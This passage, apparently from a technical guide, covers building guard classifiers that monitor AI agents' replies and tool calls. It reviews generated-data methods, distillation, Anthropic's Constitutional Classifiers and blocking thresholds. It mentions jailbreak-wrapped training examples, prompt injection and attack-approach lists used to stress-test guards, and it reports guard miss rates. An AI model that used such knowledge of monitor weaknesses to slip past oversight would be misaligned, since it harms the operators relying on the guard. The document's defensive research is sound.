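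2. For each dimension, the model lists all the reasonable values and gives each a probability. "The customer criticises and the agent agrees in two words" could be one value. Asking for a whole list at once brings up unusual values that repeated single requests would rarely produce.
3. The system draws a dimension, one of its values and a target label at random. Both labels are equally likely, and a rare value is as likely as a common one.
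4. The model writes a case that fits the draw, along with an argument for the label. The prompt asks for a case near the boundary of the rule.
5. An advocate and two judges, all played by the model, debate the label. The advocate always defends the target label. One judge's instructions favour catching violations, and the other's favour a strict reading. If either judge disagrees with the target after the first round, they read each other's arguments and vote again.
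6. The case enters the training set if both judges agree with the target label after either round. Otherwise the model rewrites the case using the judges' objections, and the debate starts again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system discards the case.

In the GPS example, both judges rejected the label in both rounds. The rewritten agent refuses to locate the technicians and gives the coordinates of two service centres instead, which makes the example a good hard negative.

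### Three questions about a bet

Mazza and Levi also show a run for a rule that requires the agent to send a set message if a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". The draw specified a compliant conversation in which the user swaps a word for its opposite, on the assumption that opposites do not count as repeats.

GPT-5-mini wrote a conversation about parlays, which are single bets made up of several "legs". The customer asks whether adding legs increases the payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, then whether removing legs decreases it. The two judges disagreed about the conversation, and they still disagreed after reading the arguments because both had changed their minds. The objection to the conversation was that all three questions rephrase one idea.

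In the rewritten conversation, the customer asks whether adding legs increases the payout, whether removing them lowers it, and whether they can cash out early. The label is now safe, because only two of the questions could count as the same. But the case no longer teaches the guard whether opposite questions count as repeats, which was the reason for writing it.

The number of repetitions the rule allows is also unclear. *BARRED* describes the compliant label as covering up to three repetitions, which would make even the original conversation compliant, but the judge who objected seems to have treated three similar questions as enough for a violation. Whoever wrote the rule could quickly settle both points, but the method has no step for asking them. An operator that uses it should read the cases on which the judges disagreed, because they show where the policy needs another sentence. Such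 cases were common during data generation for one of the four tasks. In over 30% of its 1,350 debates, the judges disagreed at some point or agreed on a label other than the target.

### The experiment

Mazza and Levi tested four rules. Two concern repetition and GPS coordinates and come from DynaBench, the collection behind DynaGuard. The third asks whether an AI agent's written plan follows its instructions, and the fourth whether a text contains health advice. The seeds were ten generated transcripts for each DynaBench rule, 30 plans for the third rule and 20 health texts for the fourth. For each rule, the system generated 1,000 training examples, which Mazza and Levi used to fine-tune GPT-4.1-nano and several sizes of Qwen2.5.

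The table shows percentage accuracy on the human-annotated test sets. The general guards are gpt-oss-safeguard and Glider, a small model built to evaluate text against many kinds of criteria.

| | Repetition (158 cases) | GPS (112) | Plans (164) | Health advice (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 |
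| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| Glider, 3.8B | 57 | 57 | 65 | 65 |

The cleanest comparison is between the same model before and after training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen started close to guessing on three of the four rules and gained between 25 and 45 points, far more than chance could produce on sets of this size. So a rule and a few seed examples, with no human labels in the training set, were enough to teach a small model a task it couldn't do before.

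Mazza and Levi also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see what they contribute. With the debate, the trained guard scored 0.85 on human-annotated cases. Without any checking, it scored 0.58. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples instead, the guard scored 0.53, about what guessing would give on a balanced set. Mazza and Levi think that a model tends to confirm its first judgement when no other model contradicts it. The result strongly supports checking labels, but not debate in particular, because they did not test having one independent model relabel each case and dropping the mismatches. That would take less compute, and an operator could try it first.

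### How far the result goes

The paper concludes that its trained models consistently beat frontier models. This is nearly true of GPT-4.1-nano, which tied with GPT-5-mini on the GPS rule and led on the others. The trained Qwen 14B clearly beat prompted GPT-5-mini only on health advice (85% against 73%). GPT-5-mini was one point better on repetition, two points better on GPS and level on plans. These gaps amount to about two conversations each, so it is fair to call the two models equally good on those three rules.

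GPT-5-mini made and judged every training example, so it makes sense that the student model matches its accuracy on the first three rules. On health advice, the student did better. Perhaps the debate produced different labels for borderline texts than GPT-5-mini gives alone, but the experiment doesn't test this. For most operators the gain from training would be a smaller and faster guard, since they could get the same accuracy on the first three rules by paying for GPT-5-mini.

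The main results are also given only as accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of violating and compliant cases, an accuracy of 93% means that the FPR and the miss rate add up to 14%, so the FPR could be anywhere from 0 to 14%. If both were 7%, the shop's guard would catch 93 of its 100 daily violations and wrongly flag 6,993 compliant replies, so about 1 flag in 76 would be right. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms a lot, but the published figures don't show how many violations the guard would then miss. The test sets are also too small to measure an FPR as low as the shop needs. With about 80 compliant conversations, the most likely number of false flags is zero whether the guard's FPR is 0.1% or 1%.

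Three of the rules are fairly concrete, because they depend on a count, a set of coordinates or a list of allowed tools. The shop's rule on disparagement is more like health advice, where reasonable people disagree about what should be allowed, and no trained model scored above 89% on it. The developers have an interest in the outcome, but they have published their code and test data, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

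### A test on real queries

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guards that JPMorgan built in a similar way and tested only on real, human-labelled queries. Harmless queries came from the bank's logs, and a model wrote violating ones to go with them. A second model received one real and one generated query, classified which was which, and output an explanation. A third model then rewrote the first model's instructions to make later queries harder to tell from real ones.

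Generating training data over multiple rounds worked well for a guard against prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions). A Gemma model with a billion parameters, trained on this data, reached a macro F1 (F1 averaged over the two classes) of 0.92 on 581 real queries, compared with 0.86 when trained on data from a single round. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 using a prompt written by another model, so a more careful prompt might narrow the gap.

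The guard against off-topic questions did much worse. It was trained on 250 harmless queries and 250 generated ones and was right on 76% of 200 real queries. But 154 of the 200 were on topic, so a guard that never flagged anything would have been right on 77%. The trained guard's macro F1 of 0.66 was still better than GPT-5.2's 0.45 and the untrained Gemma's 0.44, which suggests that it had learned something about the topic.

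This design probably gives the guard a shortcut. In the training data, a model wrote every violating query and people wrote every harmless one, so a guard could do well by learning to recognise machine-written text. Lakara and colleagues found the reverse confusion. When they let their software improve the instructions for the model that tells real queries from generated ones, that model began judging which query was harmful, so they had to keep its instructions fixed. *BARRED* avoids the problem because a model writes both kinds of example. The shop's guard would also be less exposed, since it judges the agent's replies, all of which a language model writes.

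### A large model labels and a small one learns

The other common method is distillation, which Alice uses. A large model (the teacher) labels texts, and a small model (the student) learns from them. The main attraction for an operator with saved conversations is that the texts can be real. Alice says it also sends the customer a "validation pack" before training, so that the customer can confirm that the teacher understood the policy. This would be a good time to catch questions such as whether opposites count as repeats.

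Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, measured the error rates of guards built by distillation. Their teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in under eight hours on one modest graphics card. They trained students of several sizes on those labels, then tested the teacher and students on 6,361 prompts that the teacher had never labelled, so a student's score measures more than how well it copied the teacher.

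| | Parameters | FPR on 600 harmless prompts | Recall on 5,761 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 with LoRA | 0.5 billion | 3.8% | 70.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 10.3% | 77.1% |

The half-billion-parameter student performed about as well as a teacher sixteen times its size. Its FPR was lower, but the difference, 23 false alarms against 29, is within chance. The harmless prompts include a disproportionate number that look dangerous, so these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary messages. The smallest models did badly on the harmless prompts. A classifier based only on which words and letter sequences occur wrongly flagged 25% of them, and a 22-million-parameter neural model wrongly flagged 21%.

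A student also learns its teacher's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their teacher tended to label text containing personal data as acceptable, even in a dataset made up entirely of such text. It also labelled some prompts as safe in two collections that contain only attacks. They could correct these labels because they knew what the datasets contained. The corrections affected only about 2% of the training data, and in a single run on one of the smaller students they made no clear difference to its scores. The shop can check for such mistakes before choosing a teacher by having it label the managers' 20 replies. If the teacher labels "You're not wrong" as compliant, it will make the same mistake in thousands of training examples.

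The balance of classes in the training data also matters. Two-thirds of the prompts were safe, and the smaller student's recall fell from 49% to 26% when the rare categories were not given extra weight. Extra weight distorts the guard's scores, as does a training set in which half the examples are violations, so the operator has to correct for this when setting the threshold.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

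The best-known guards trained on generated data are older than all of these. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. Their recipe was:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes the chemistry of cooking and cleaning products.
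2. Have a model without safety training write requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Then have another model remove any refusals that slipped in.
3. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. Add a pool of harmless conversations, which came from contractors and not from Anthropic's users.
5. Fine-tune two Claude models on the result, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers as the guarded model writes them.

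The permitted list was as important as the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the permitted list but kept the pool of ordinary conversations. They report that including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. The classifiers trained with them caught more attacks because the thresholds had to keep false positives below a set limit, and a classifier that confuses cooking with weapons can meet that limit only by letting more attacks through.

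The permitted list covered harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry (such as making a fake ID), and everyday topics. Leaving out any of the three made the classifiers worse. The shop's labelled set needs the equivalent groups, which are near-misses, violations of other rules, and ordinary messages. In early experiments, adding permitted categories that an earlier version had wrongly refused also reduced false positives. One prototype refused about 44% of traffic, and the later version that improved on it had a longer permitted list, among other changes.

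Anthropic's experience also suggests a condition for using boundary cases, as BARRED does. For its chemical-weapons classifiers, the team left out examples from automated attacks because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. Sharma and colleagues advise keeping harmless examples away from the boundary. The two approaches are consistent if near-boundary examples help only when their labels have been checked, which fits the drop to 0.58 when Mazza and Levi skipped the check.

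Some false positives remained after this work. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the classifiers' limited understanding, since larger ones made fewer such errors. The permitted list may also have contributed, because much of it concerns household products and school chemistry, and a category missing from the list gets no examples of its own.

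### What the generator can't know

A generated training set comes mainly from the operator's written policy, which doesn't describe the traffic the guard will see. *BARRED* tests each rule on human-annotated cases and on a second set that a model wrote and a person verified. The trained Qwen 14B scored 97% on the generated GPS cases and 85% on the human-annotated ones. For health advice the scores were 98% and 85%, and for repetition they were about the same. A team that generates both its training set and its test set could therefore overestimate its guard's score by more than ten points with no sign of the error.

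More variety may not close this gap. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found that models trained on generated data did worse than models trained on real data, even where the generated data was more varied. The generated texts covered the full range of the real ones and extended well beyond it, which suggests that much of the training used cases that people don't produce.

Generated data still works better than real data when there are very few real examples. In the study of prompting for varied data mentioned above, which classified software requirements, 500 generated examples per label beat 131 real ones by up to 15.4 points on one task. On tasks with 956 real examples, the real data did better. A shop with 20 labelled replies is well below the point where real data works better, but it will get closer as the managers label more of the agent's replies.

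Generated data can also miss exceptions that the policy doesn't write down. Suppose Brand X has stopped making spare lids, and the shop's managers have long let staff tell customers so, because people kept ordering jars they couldn't close. Under clause 3 this is an unfavourable statement about a competitor, and the comparison sheet lists no spare parts, so clause 4 doesn't exempt it. A generator that follows the clauses will label every such reply violating, two judges who read the same clauses will agree, and the guard will block the reply with high confidence. The managers' labels won't prevent this if the method uses unlabelled seeds, as BARRED does.

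The shop can find exceptions like this one by running the trained guard over a few hundred old chats written by its staff and asking the managers to review every flag. Where staff broke the written rule with the managers' approval, the policy is missing a clause. Once the managers add it, the shop has to regenerate the affected examples, since the old ones still follow the old rule.

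## Training a guard to judge an agent's tool calls

A labeller can judge most generated replies from the text and the comparison sheet, but whether a refund call is compliant depends on the shop's records. Each training example of a refund call therefore needs a set of records that fits the call.

### What counts as a violation

Shang and colleagues define a violation for a single proposed call. A policy has a set of permitted tools *T*, a set of permitted resources *R* and a set of conditions *C*. Each condition φ takes the call's arguments and the current state *s* and returns true or false. A call violates the policy if at least one of these holds:

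- *V*₀: the tool is not in *T*.
- *V*₁: some condition φ in *C* is false for these arguments and *s*.
- *V*₂: the call touches a resource outside *R*.

A condition returns true for any call it doesn't cover, so a rule about refunds never blocks an order lookup. For the shop, *T* would hold the lookup and refund tools, and *R* would hold the orders of the customer in the conversation. If the refund limit applies to the whole order, the condition is that all refunds on the order, including this one, total $200 or less, or that an approval is on record.

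| Proposed call | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the customer's account | – | Forbidden tool (*V*₀) |
| Refund $450 on order 4417 | No approval | Unmet condition (*V*₁) |
| Refund $150 on order 4417 | $150 already refunded, no approval | Unmet condition (*V*₁) |
| Refund $90 on order 5020 | The order is another customer's | Unauthorised resource (*V*₂) |
| Refund $450 on order 4417 | Approval on record | Compliant |

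A list of banned tools would stop only the account deletion. The second $150 refund looks harmless by itself, but a guard can catch it with an ordinary condition check if the state includes the earlier refund.

### When code should make the decision

A rule that code can check exactly, like the refund limit, doesn't need a guard. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such rules are by manually judging whether code could enforce each requirement in the policies of three agent benchmarks, covering customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of those 93 needed only simple measures, mostly checking a call's arguments before it runs. Excluding the medical policy, which a model wrote, the share is 59 of 69 (86%).

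The rest fell into four groups: tone and style, not making things up, following a set order of steps, and rules that need common sense. Under one customer-service rule, the agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that an operator can make such a rule enforceable by changing it, for instance by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". That change would deny compensation to nearly every customer with a fair claim.

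Writing the code by hand takes time, and having a model write it introduces errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model translate the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into rules for a program that allows or blocks each call. A mechanical check could find defects in 37% of the raw candidate rules for airline and 13% of those for retail. One retail candidate blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have used any tool. An airline rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

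The repaired program cut the airline's violations from 234 of 353 calls that changed something (66%) to 3 of 116 (3%), and the shop's from 188 of 611 (31%) to 40 of 582 (7%). The airline's starting rate depends on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 37%. Airline task success also rose. On a different benchmark, one automatic repair broadened a narrow condition in the rules for a workplace-chat agent. Attacks that got a call executed fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

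Some systems that check calls with code still depend on a model's judgement. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a model turns the operator's request into a Python function, and at run time a model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text. If it misreads the amount of a refund, the function can return the wrong verdict even when its code is correct.

This leaves a trained guard to handle rules that nobody has written as code, rules that need interpretation, and rules that depend on facts recorded only as free text.

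### Building cases by running the calls

Shang and colleagues start from 698 simulated workplaces in a collection called Agent World Model. Each one has a small database and a set of tools, and software can reset it to its starting state. Their system, AgentPolicyForge, makes the guard's training data from them:

1. A template such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes a rule for one workplace, such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500". There are ten families of template. The closest to the shop's refund rule requires an approval field above a set amount. Each template comes with a short program, the verifier, that can check the rule.
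2. The system writes a seed, which is a structured plan for one case. It names the rules, the operation and the key values, for instance a $650 transfer that breaks the limit or a $300 transfer that doesn't.
3. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, turns the seed into a user's request.
4. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 receives the request without the policy and proposes a call.
5. The system runs the call from the workplace's starting state. It discards calls that fail or don't match the request.
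6. Sonnet 5, now acting as a judge, labels each remaining call from the policy and the record of what happened. The verifier checks the same call, and the system drops cases that the verifier can't decide.
7. The guard, an open model called Qwen3-14B, trains on a set balanced between violating and compliant calls.

The last five steps repeat for ten rounds. Each round uses 100 violating and 100 compliant seeds and deliberately includes violations the current guard missed and compliant calls it wrongly blocked. The model that writes the violating requests draws on a list of approaches that have worked before, which grew from 18 entries to 25 as new ones proved useful in the training workplaces.

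The source pool contained 5,655 usable seeds, about half of each kind, but ten rounds of 200 seeds can use at most 2,000 of them. The rounds made 5,000 attempts to generate a case and kept 1,504 training records, some of which may repeat between rounds. People did not label these records, but they did review the test cases, which came from 254 other workplaces.

The two sources of labels often disagreed about violations. In the released data, the verifier labelled 1,095 calls violating, and Sonnet 5 labelled 180 of those (16%) compliant. The reverse happened for 11 of 1,941 calls. Shang and colleagues haven't settled all of these disagreements, so the accuracy of the training labels is unknown.

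### What ten rounds of training changed

PolicyGym includes both the training data and the test set. Each episode consists of one request and the calls the agent proposed in response. The test set has 1,070 "in-domain" episodes from workplaces similar to those used in training and 304 "out-of-domain" episodes from other groups of workplaces. Half are threat episodes, which contain a violating call, and half are benign. Every violating call uses a permitted tool. The table shows the share of threat episodes in which a violating call ran and the share of benign episodes that were interrupted. For the prompted agent, which has no separate guard, the second figure counts refused requests.

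| | In-domain: violation ran | In-domain: benign blocked | Out-of-domain: violation ran | Out-of-domain: benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% | 8.79% | 13.16% | 9.21% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.52% | 2.80% | 28.29% | 0.66% |
| Phi-4, prompted | 14.95% | 28.41% | 17.11% | 31.58% |
| GPT-6-luna, prompted | 16.64% | 15.14% | 13.82% | 19.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 10.47% | 5.23% | 14.47% | 6.58% |
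| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 19.63% | 3.55% | 17.11% | 1.97% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 8.22% | 7.48% | 7.89% | 5.92% |

Training reduced the number of in-domain violations executed from 105 to 44 out of 535, but it raised the number of benign episodes blocked from 19 to 40 out of 535. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, violations also fell, from 33.1% to 21.1%, and benign blocks rose from 2.8% to 10.3%.

The trained guard did better on both measures than the agent that had the policy in its prompt. But the guard judged fixed calls from an agent that hadn't seen the policy, while the prompted agent could change its plans. An operator would probably use both, and the table doesn't show how much the guard adds when the agent already has the policy.

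PolicyGuard-4B, which Wen and colleagues trained on web-agent records, blocked the fewest benign episodes but let through the most violations. Giving it each episode's complete record instead of one call at a time barely changed either figure. It was trained on clicks and form entries, which may explain why it missed so many unauthorised transfers and record changes.

Code can check all ten families of rules in PolicyGym, and Shang and colleagues say that operators with complete coded checks can use them directly. The results don't show how well the guard would judge rules that no verifier could decide, such as one that depends on whether a customer has asked for compensation.

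When the guard learned from the verifier's labels instead of Sonnet 5's, it let violations run in 11.4% of in-domain threat episodes and blocked 6.5% of benign ones. Out of domain, it blocked 2.6% of benign episodes, less than half the rate of the guard trained on Sonnet 5's labels, but let more violations run. Each run generated its own cases, so the labels may not be the only cause of these differences.

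### Why misses alone can't rank these guards

The trained guard let through 12 fewer violations than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the in-domain test, but it also blocked 12 more benign episodes. The test has equal numbers of violating and benign episodes, unlike real traffic. If 1 in 100 of the shop's tasks contained a violating call, then in 10,000 tasks the trained guard would let about 8 violations run and block 741 legitimate tasks, while Haiku would let about 10 run and block 518. For each extra violation it stopped, the trained guard would block about 99 more legitimate tasks than Haiku, or about 34 more than its own untrained version. These figures assume that the shop's tasks resemble the test cases, which they probably don't in detail, but they show why the guard with the lowest miss rate in the table isn't necessarily the best.

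The guard's rule for blocking matters as much as its training. Its output is a level from 0 (pass) to 4 (block), and level 2 asks for verification. In the table above, only level 4 stops a call. Shang and colleagues also rescored the same outputs with every call at level 2 or higher blocked:

| In-domain episodes | Violation ran | Benign blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, blocks at level 4 | 19.63% | 3.55% |
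| Untrained, blocks at level 2 | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Trained, blocks at level 4 | 8.22% | 7.48% |
| Trained, blocks at level 2 | 2.99% | 12.52% |

The untrained guard under the stricter rule let far fewer violations run than the trained guard under the looser one. It had already flagged most violations, but at the level that calls for verification. Under the stricter rule, training prevented only one more violation in 535, though it also kept the guard from blocking 11 benign episodes.

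For a fair comparison, suppose the shop used the untrained guard with the stricter rule on a random 36% of tasks and the looser rule on the rest. It would then block 7.5% of benign episodes, the same share as the trained guard at level 4. Violations would get through in about 13.8% of threat episodes, compared with 8.2% for the trained guard. So training helped, but by about half as much as the fall from 19.63% to 8.22% suggests.

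The growing list of attack approaches also made little difference when both guards blocked at level 2. Violations then ran in 2.80% of in-domain threat episodes for a guard trained for ten rounds with the list fixed at its original 18 entries, and in 2.99% for the guard trained with the growing list. Without blocking at level 2, the rates were 10.84% and 8.22%. In 13 of the 15 in-domain episodes that only the growing-list guard stopped, the fixed-list guard had already asked for verification.

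Training made over-blocking worse on unfamiliar cases. In 180 more cases, a model, Qwen-AgentWorld, simulated the tools. The trained guard let through only 2 of the 90 violations, compared with 18 for the untrained guard. But it also blocked 43 of the 90 compliant calls, while the untrained guard blocked 31. These results give an operator little reason to adopt a guard trained on other companies' policies without retraining it.

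### Violations spread across several actions

Every violation in PolicyGym depends on one call's arguments, resources or state, so it doesn't test whether a guard can notice a shopping agent gradually exceeding its $200 budget. Wen and colleagues designed PolicyGuardBench for rules that depend on the whole record of a task. They started from the logs of 733 tasks a web agent had carried out on test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, and rewrote them as short steps such as "Click button 'View Order'". GPT-4o drafted two or three rules for each record, and manual filtering left 2,195. Pairing rules with records gave more than 314,000 combinations, of which they kept 59,997.

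People labelled a sample, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the rest by imitating their judgements. Doubtful cases went back to people. Annotators later relabelled 287 pairs independently and agreed with 89.8% of the original labels.

PolicyGuard-4B started as an open model that got 69% of the test pairs right. Fine-tuning on about four-fifths of the pairs raised that to 90.1%, and the guard took 22.5 milliseconds per case. No task's record appeared in both training and testing. With one website left out of training, accuracy averaged 90.8% on that site and 93.3% on the others. The guard's 90.1% is about as high as the second annotators' agreement with the labels, so a higher score would be hard to interpret.

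Wen and colleagues also found that 90.3% of the guard's errors were missed violations, which works out to about 19% of violations missed and 1.5% of compliant pairs wrongly flagged. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained was almost equally accurate on the same test, at 90.8%, but it missed 9.9% of violations and wrongly flagged 8.6% of compliant pairs, nearly six times as many as the first guard.

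Wen and colleagues report that the misses often involved rules that depend on several actions, although the error rate was only slightly higher on records longer than nine steps (10.0% against 8.4%). Other common mistakes came from the text format. For instance, the guard confused clicking on a text box with typing into it, and missed that the agent had skipped a final confirmation.

The group also tested whether a guard can judge a task before it is finished, by cutting the records off after one to five steps and relabelling them. PolicyGuard-4B was right on 91% of the one-step records and 82% of the five-step ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that harmless early steps dilute the warning signs. A simpler explanation is that most one-step records are probably compliant, so a guard that never flags anything would score well on them. Llama 3.2 3B, which seldom flagged anything correctly on full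 records, also scored 91% on one-step records and fell to 57% on five-step ones.

In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B checked each action before the agent took it and blocked 72% of the actions that broke a rule. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the gain may be only three tasks.

A running total handles some of these violations better than a longer record. If the shop's system adds up the refunds on each order and gives the guard (or the coded rule) the sum, the guard doesn't have to find the earlier refund among 30 steps. This works for sums and counts, but it won't help with a customer who splits one unreasonable request into five that each look reasonable, because no field in the database records what the customer is trying to do.

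### Choosing which policy applies

Larger operators may have dozens of policies, and the guards in SafePyramid did worse when they had to apply a long policy all at once. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to pick the relevant policies before judging. The guard sees the agent's record and a one-line description of each policy's scope in a library. It requests the full text of up to five policies, then gives its reasons and a verdict of safe or unsafe.

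A model wrote more than 20,000 training records, and the team paired each with the policy that applies to it. The guard learned from 5,000 of them by imitation and from 14,425 by reinforcement learning. The reward gave a weight of 0.3 to choosing the right policy, 0.6 to reaching the right verdict and 0.1 to using a valid format. Each example had its own library of 15 to 35 policies, including at least two decoys. The team shuffled and renumbered the policies for each example so that the guard couldn't memorize a policy's position or number.

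On 500 validation records, the errors changed as follows:

| | Correct verdict | Safe record flagged | Unsafe record passed | Wrong policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 84.2% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| The same, without choosing a policy | 87.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% | – |

These figures are all shares of the whole validation set. Having the guard choose a policy improved the result by two points over reinforcement learning without that step, mostly by reducing false alarms. The guard's choices may have improved partly because it requested more policies. It went from 1.9 per record to 3.2 during training, and a choice counts as right if the correct policy is anywhere among those requested. However, it selected decoys less than 1% of the time.

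RePolicy averages an F1 of 88.2 on six public benchmarks, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76.5 for a 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard. But F1 ignores compliant cases that the guard correctly passes, and 74% of the benchmark records are unsafe, including every record in one of the six, so a guard that flagged everything would average 79.8. On OpenAgentSafety, it would score 79.1, higher than RePolicy's 62.8 and every other model compared. The validation table is therefore better evidence than the benchmark average because it counts false alarms separately, though a model wrote the validation records too.

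Jiang and colleagues assume that the library always contains a policy that fits, and they test libraries of at most 50 policies. For tool calls, a shop can often avoid the problem by choosing the policy in code. If the agent proposes a refund, for example, the code gives the guard the refund policy. A learned method of choosing is more useful for replies, because the format doesn't show whether a message concerns a competitor, a recall or a complaint.

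### Operators without a test environment

AgentPolicyForge used 698 resettable workplaces to cover ten families of rules across unrelated businesses. A shop with one agent needs only a copy of its own order database with invented customers, its two or three tools connected to that copy, and a script that restores the database after each call. It can then write seeds around its own limits, such as refunds of $199, $200 and $201 with and without approval. None of the studies reports how many seeds a guard for a single rule would need.

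If the shop can't use even a copy, it can use its logs. Yu and colleagues replay each coded rule over recorded conversations from an agent that had no such checks, and count how often the rule would have refused a call in a task that succeeded. In a telecom test, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model had turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue, and on replay the rule refused 47 of 49 legitimate payment requests. The same condition on the tool that restores a customer's phone line refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment-request rule needed fixing.

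Replay takes little compute because code gives the same answer every time and the recorded tasks don't have to run again. A shop can also replay its records through a trained or prompted guard, with one model call per recorded action. But after a refusal, the record continues as it did originally, whereas a live agent would try something else. A task that ended well may also contain a call that broke the rules, so a manager has to review the refusals before the shop counts them as false alarms. With invoices, approvals and a few hundred past refunds, that review takes perhaps a day. The refunds that staff made properly also give the shop real compliant examples, which it would otherwise have to generate.

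## Setting the blocking threshold and measuring the false-positive rate

The probe and the fine-tuned model described earlier score each reply between 0 and 1, and the shop must choose the blocking threshold. One way to set it needs only compliant cases, so the shop can also use the old chats and properly made refunds that the managers have reviewed.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a reply has probability *p* of violating the policy. If the guard blocks it, the block is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the guard lets the reply through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which is the same as

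*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongly blocked reply costs the shop $4 in staff time and annoyance, and a disparaging reply that reaches a customer costs $36 on average, the guard should block a reply whenever the probability *p* that it is disparaging is above 4/40, or 10%. At that threshold, the shop would block some replies that are probably fine.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule and notes that the costs can differ from case to case. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent. The same applies to refunds whose approval exists only as a chat message. If a wrong block costs $10 and an improper refund loses the full amount, the blocking threshold is 3.8% for a $250 refund and 1% for a $990 one.

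Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known dataset of loan applications assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. For the shop, a correct flag also has a cost if a person reviews it. If that review costs *k*, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − *k*). A review cost of $2 raises the threshold only from 10% to 10.5%.

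The rule assumes that *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that, for instance, 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 are violations. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool that avoids the need for calibrated scores by trying many cut-offs on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The tool needs a fair number of labelled violations, which the shop doesn't have.

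### Correcting the score for the base rate

Even a well-calibrated score is wrong in use if half the training cases were violating and almost no real ones are. Elkan proves a correction for this. For a guard trained on equal numbers of violating and compliant cases, with score *s* and true base rate *b*, the probability of a violation is

*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)).

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.99 gives 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 0.09.

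| Score after balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

For the shop's 10% threshold, the guard should block at scores above about 0.991. If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, it should block only above 0.999. A guard with the usual default threshold of 0.5 would block replies with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being violations.

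The correction assumes that violating cases look the same in training and in use, and that compliant cases do too. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that whoever builds the training set may therefore choose examples by their label but not by their content. The shop chose by content when it filled the compliant half with hard negatives. Suppose half of its compliant training examples discuss a rival, but only 1 in 100 compliant replies do in real traffic. Their share of compliant replies is then 50 times smaller than in training, so a reply about a rival that scores 0.99 has about an 83% probability of being a violation, not the 9% the correction gives. The correction is still a good reason not to read 0.99 as near certainty, but it can be badly wrong for an individual reply.

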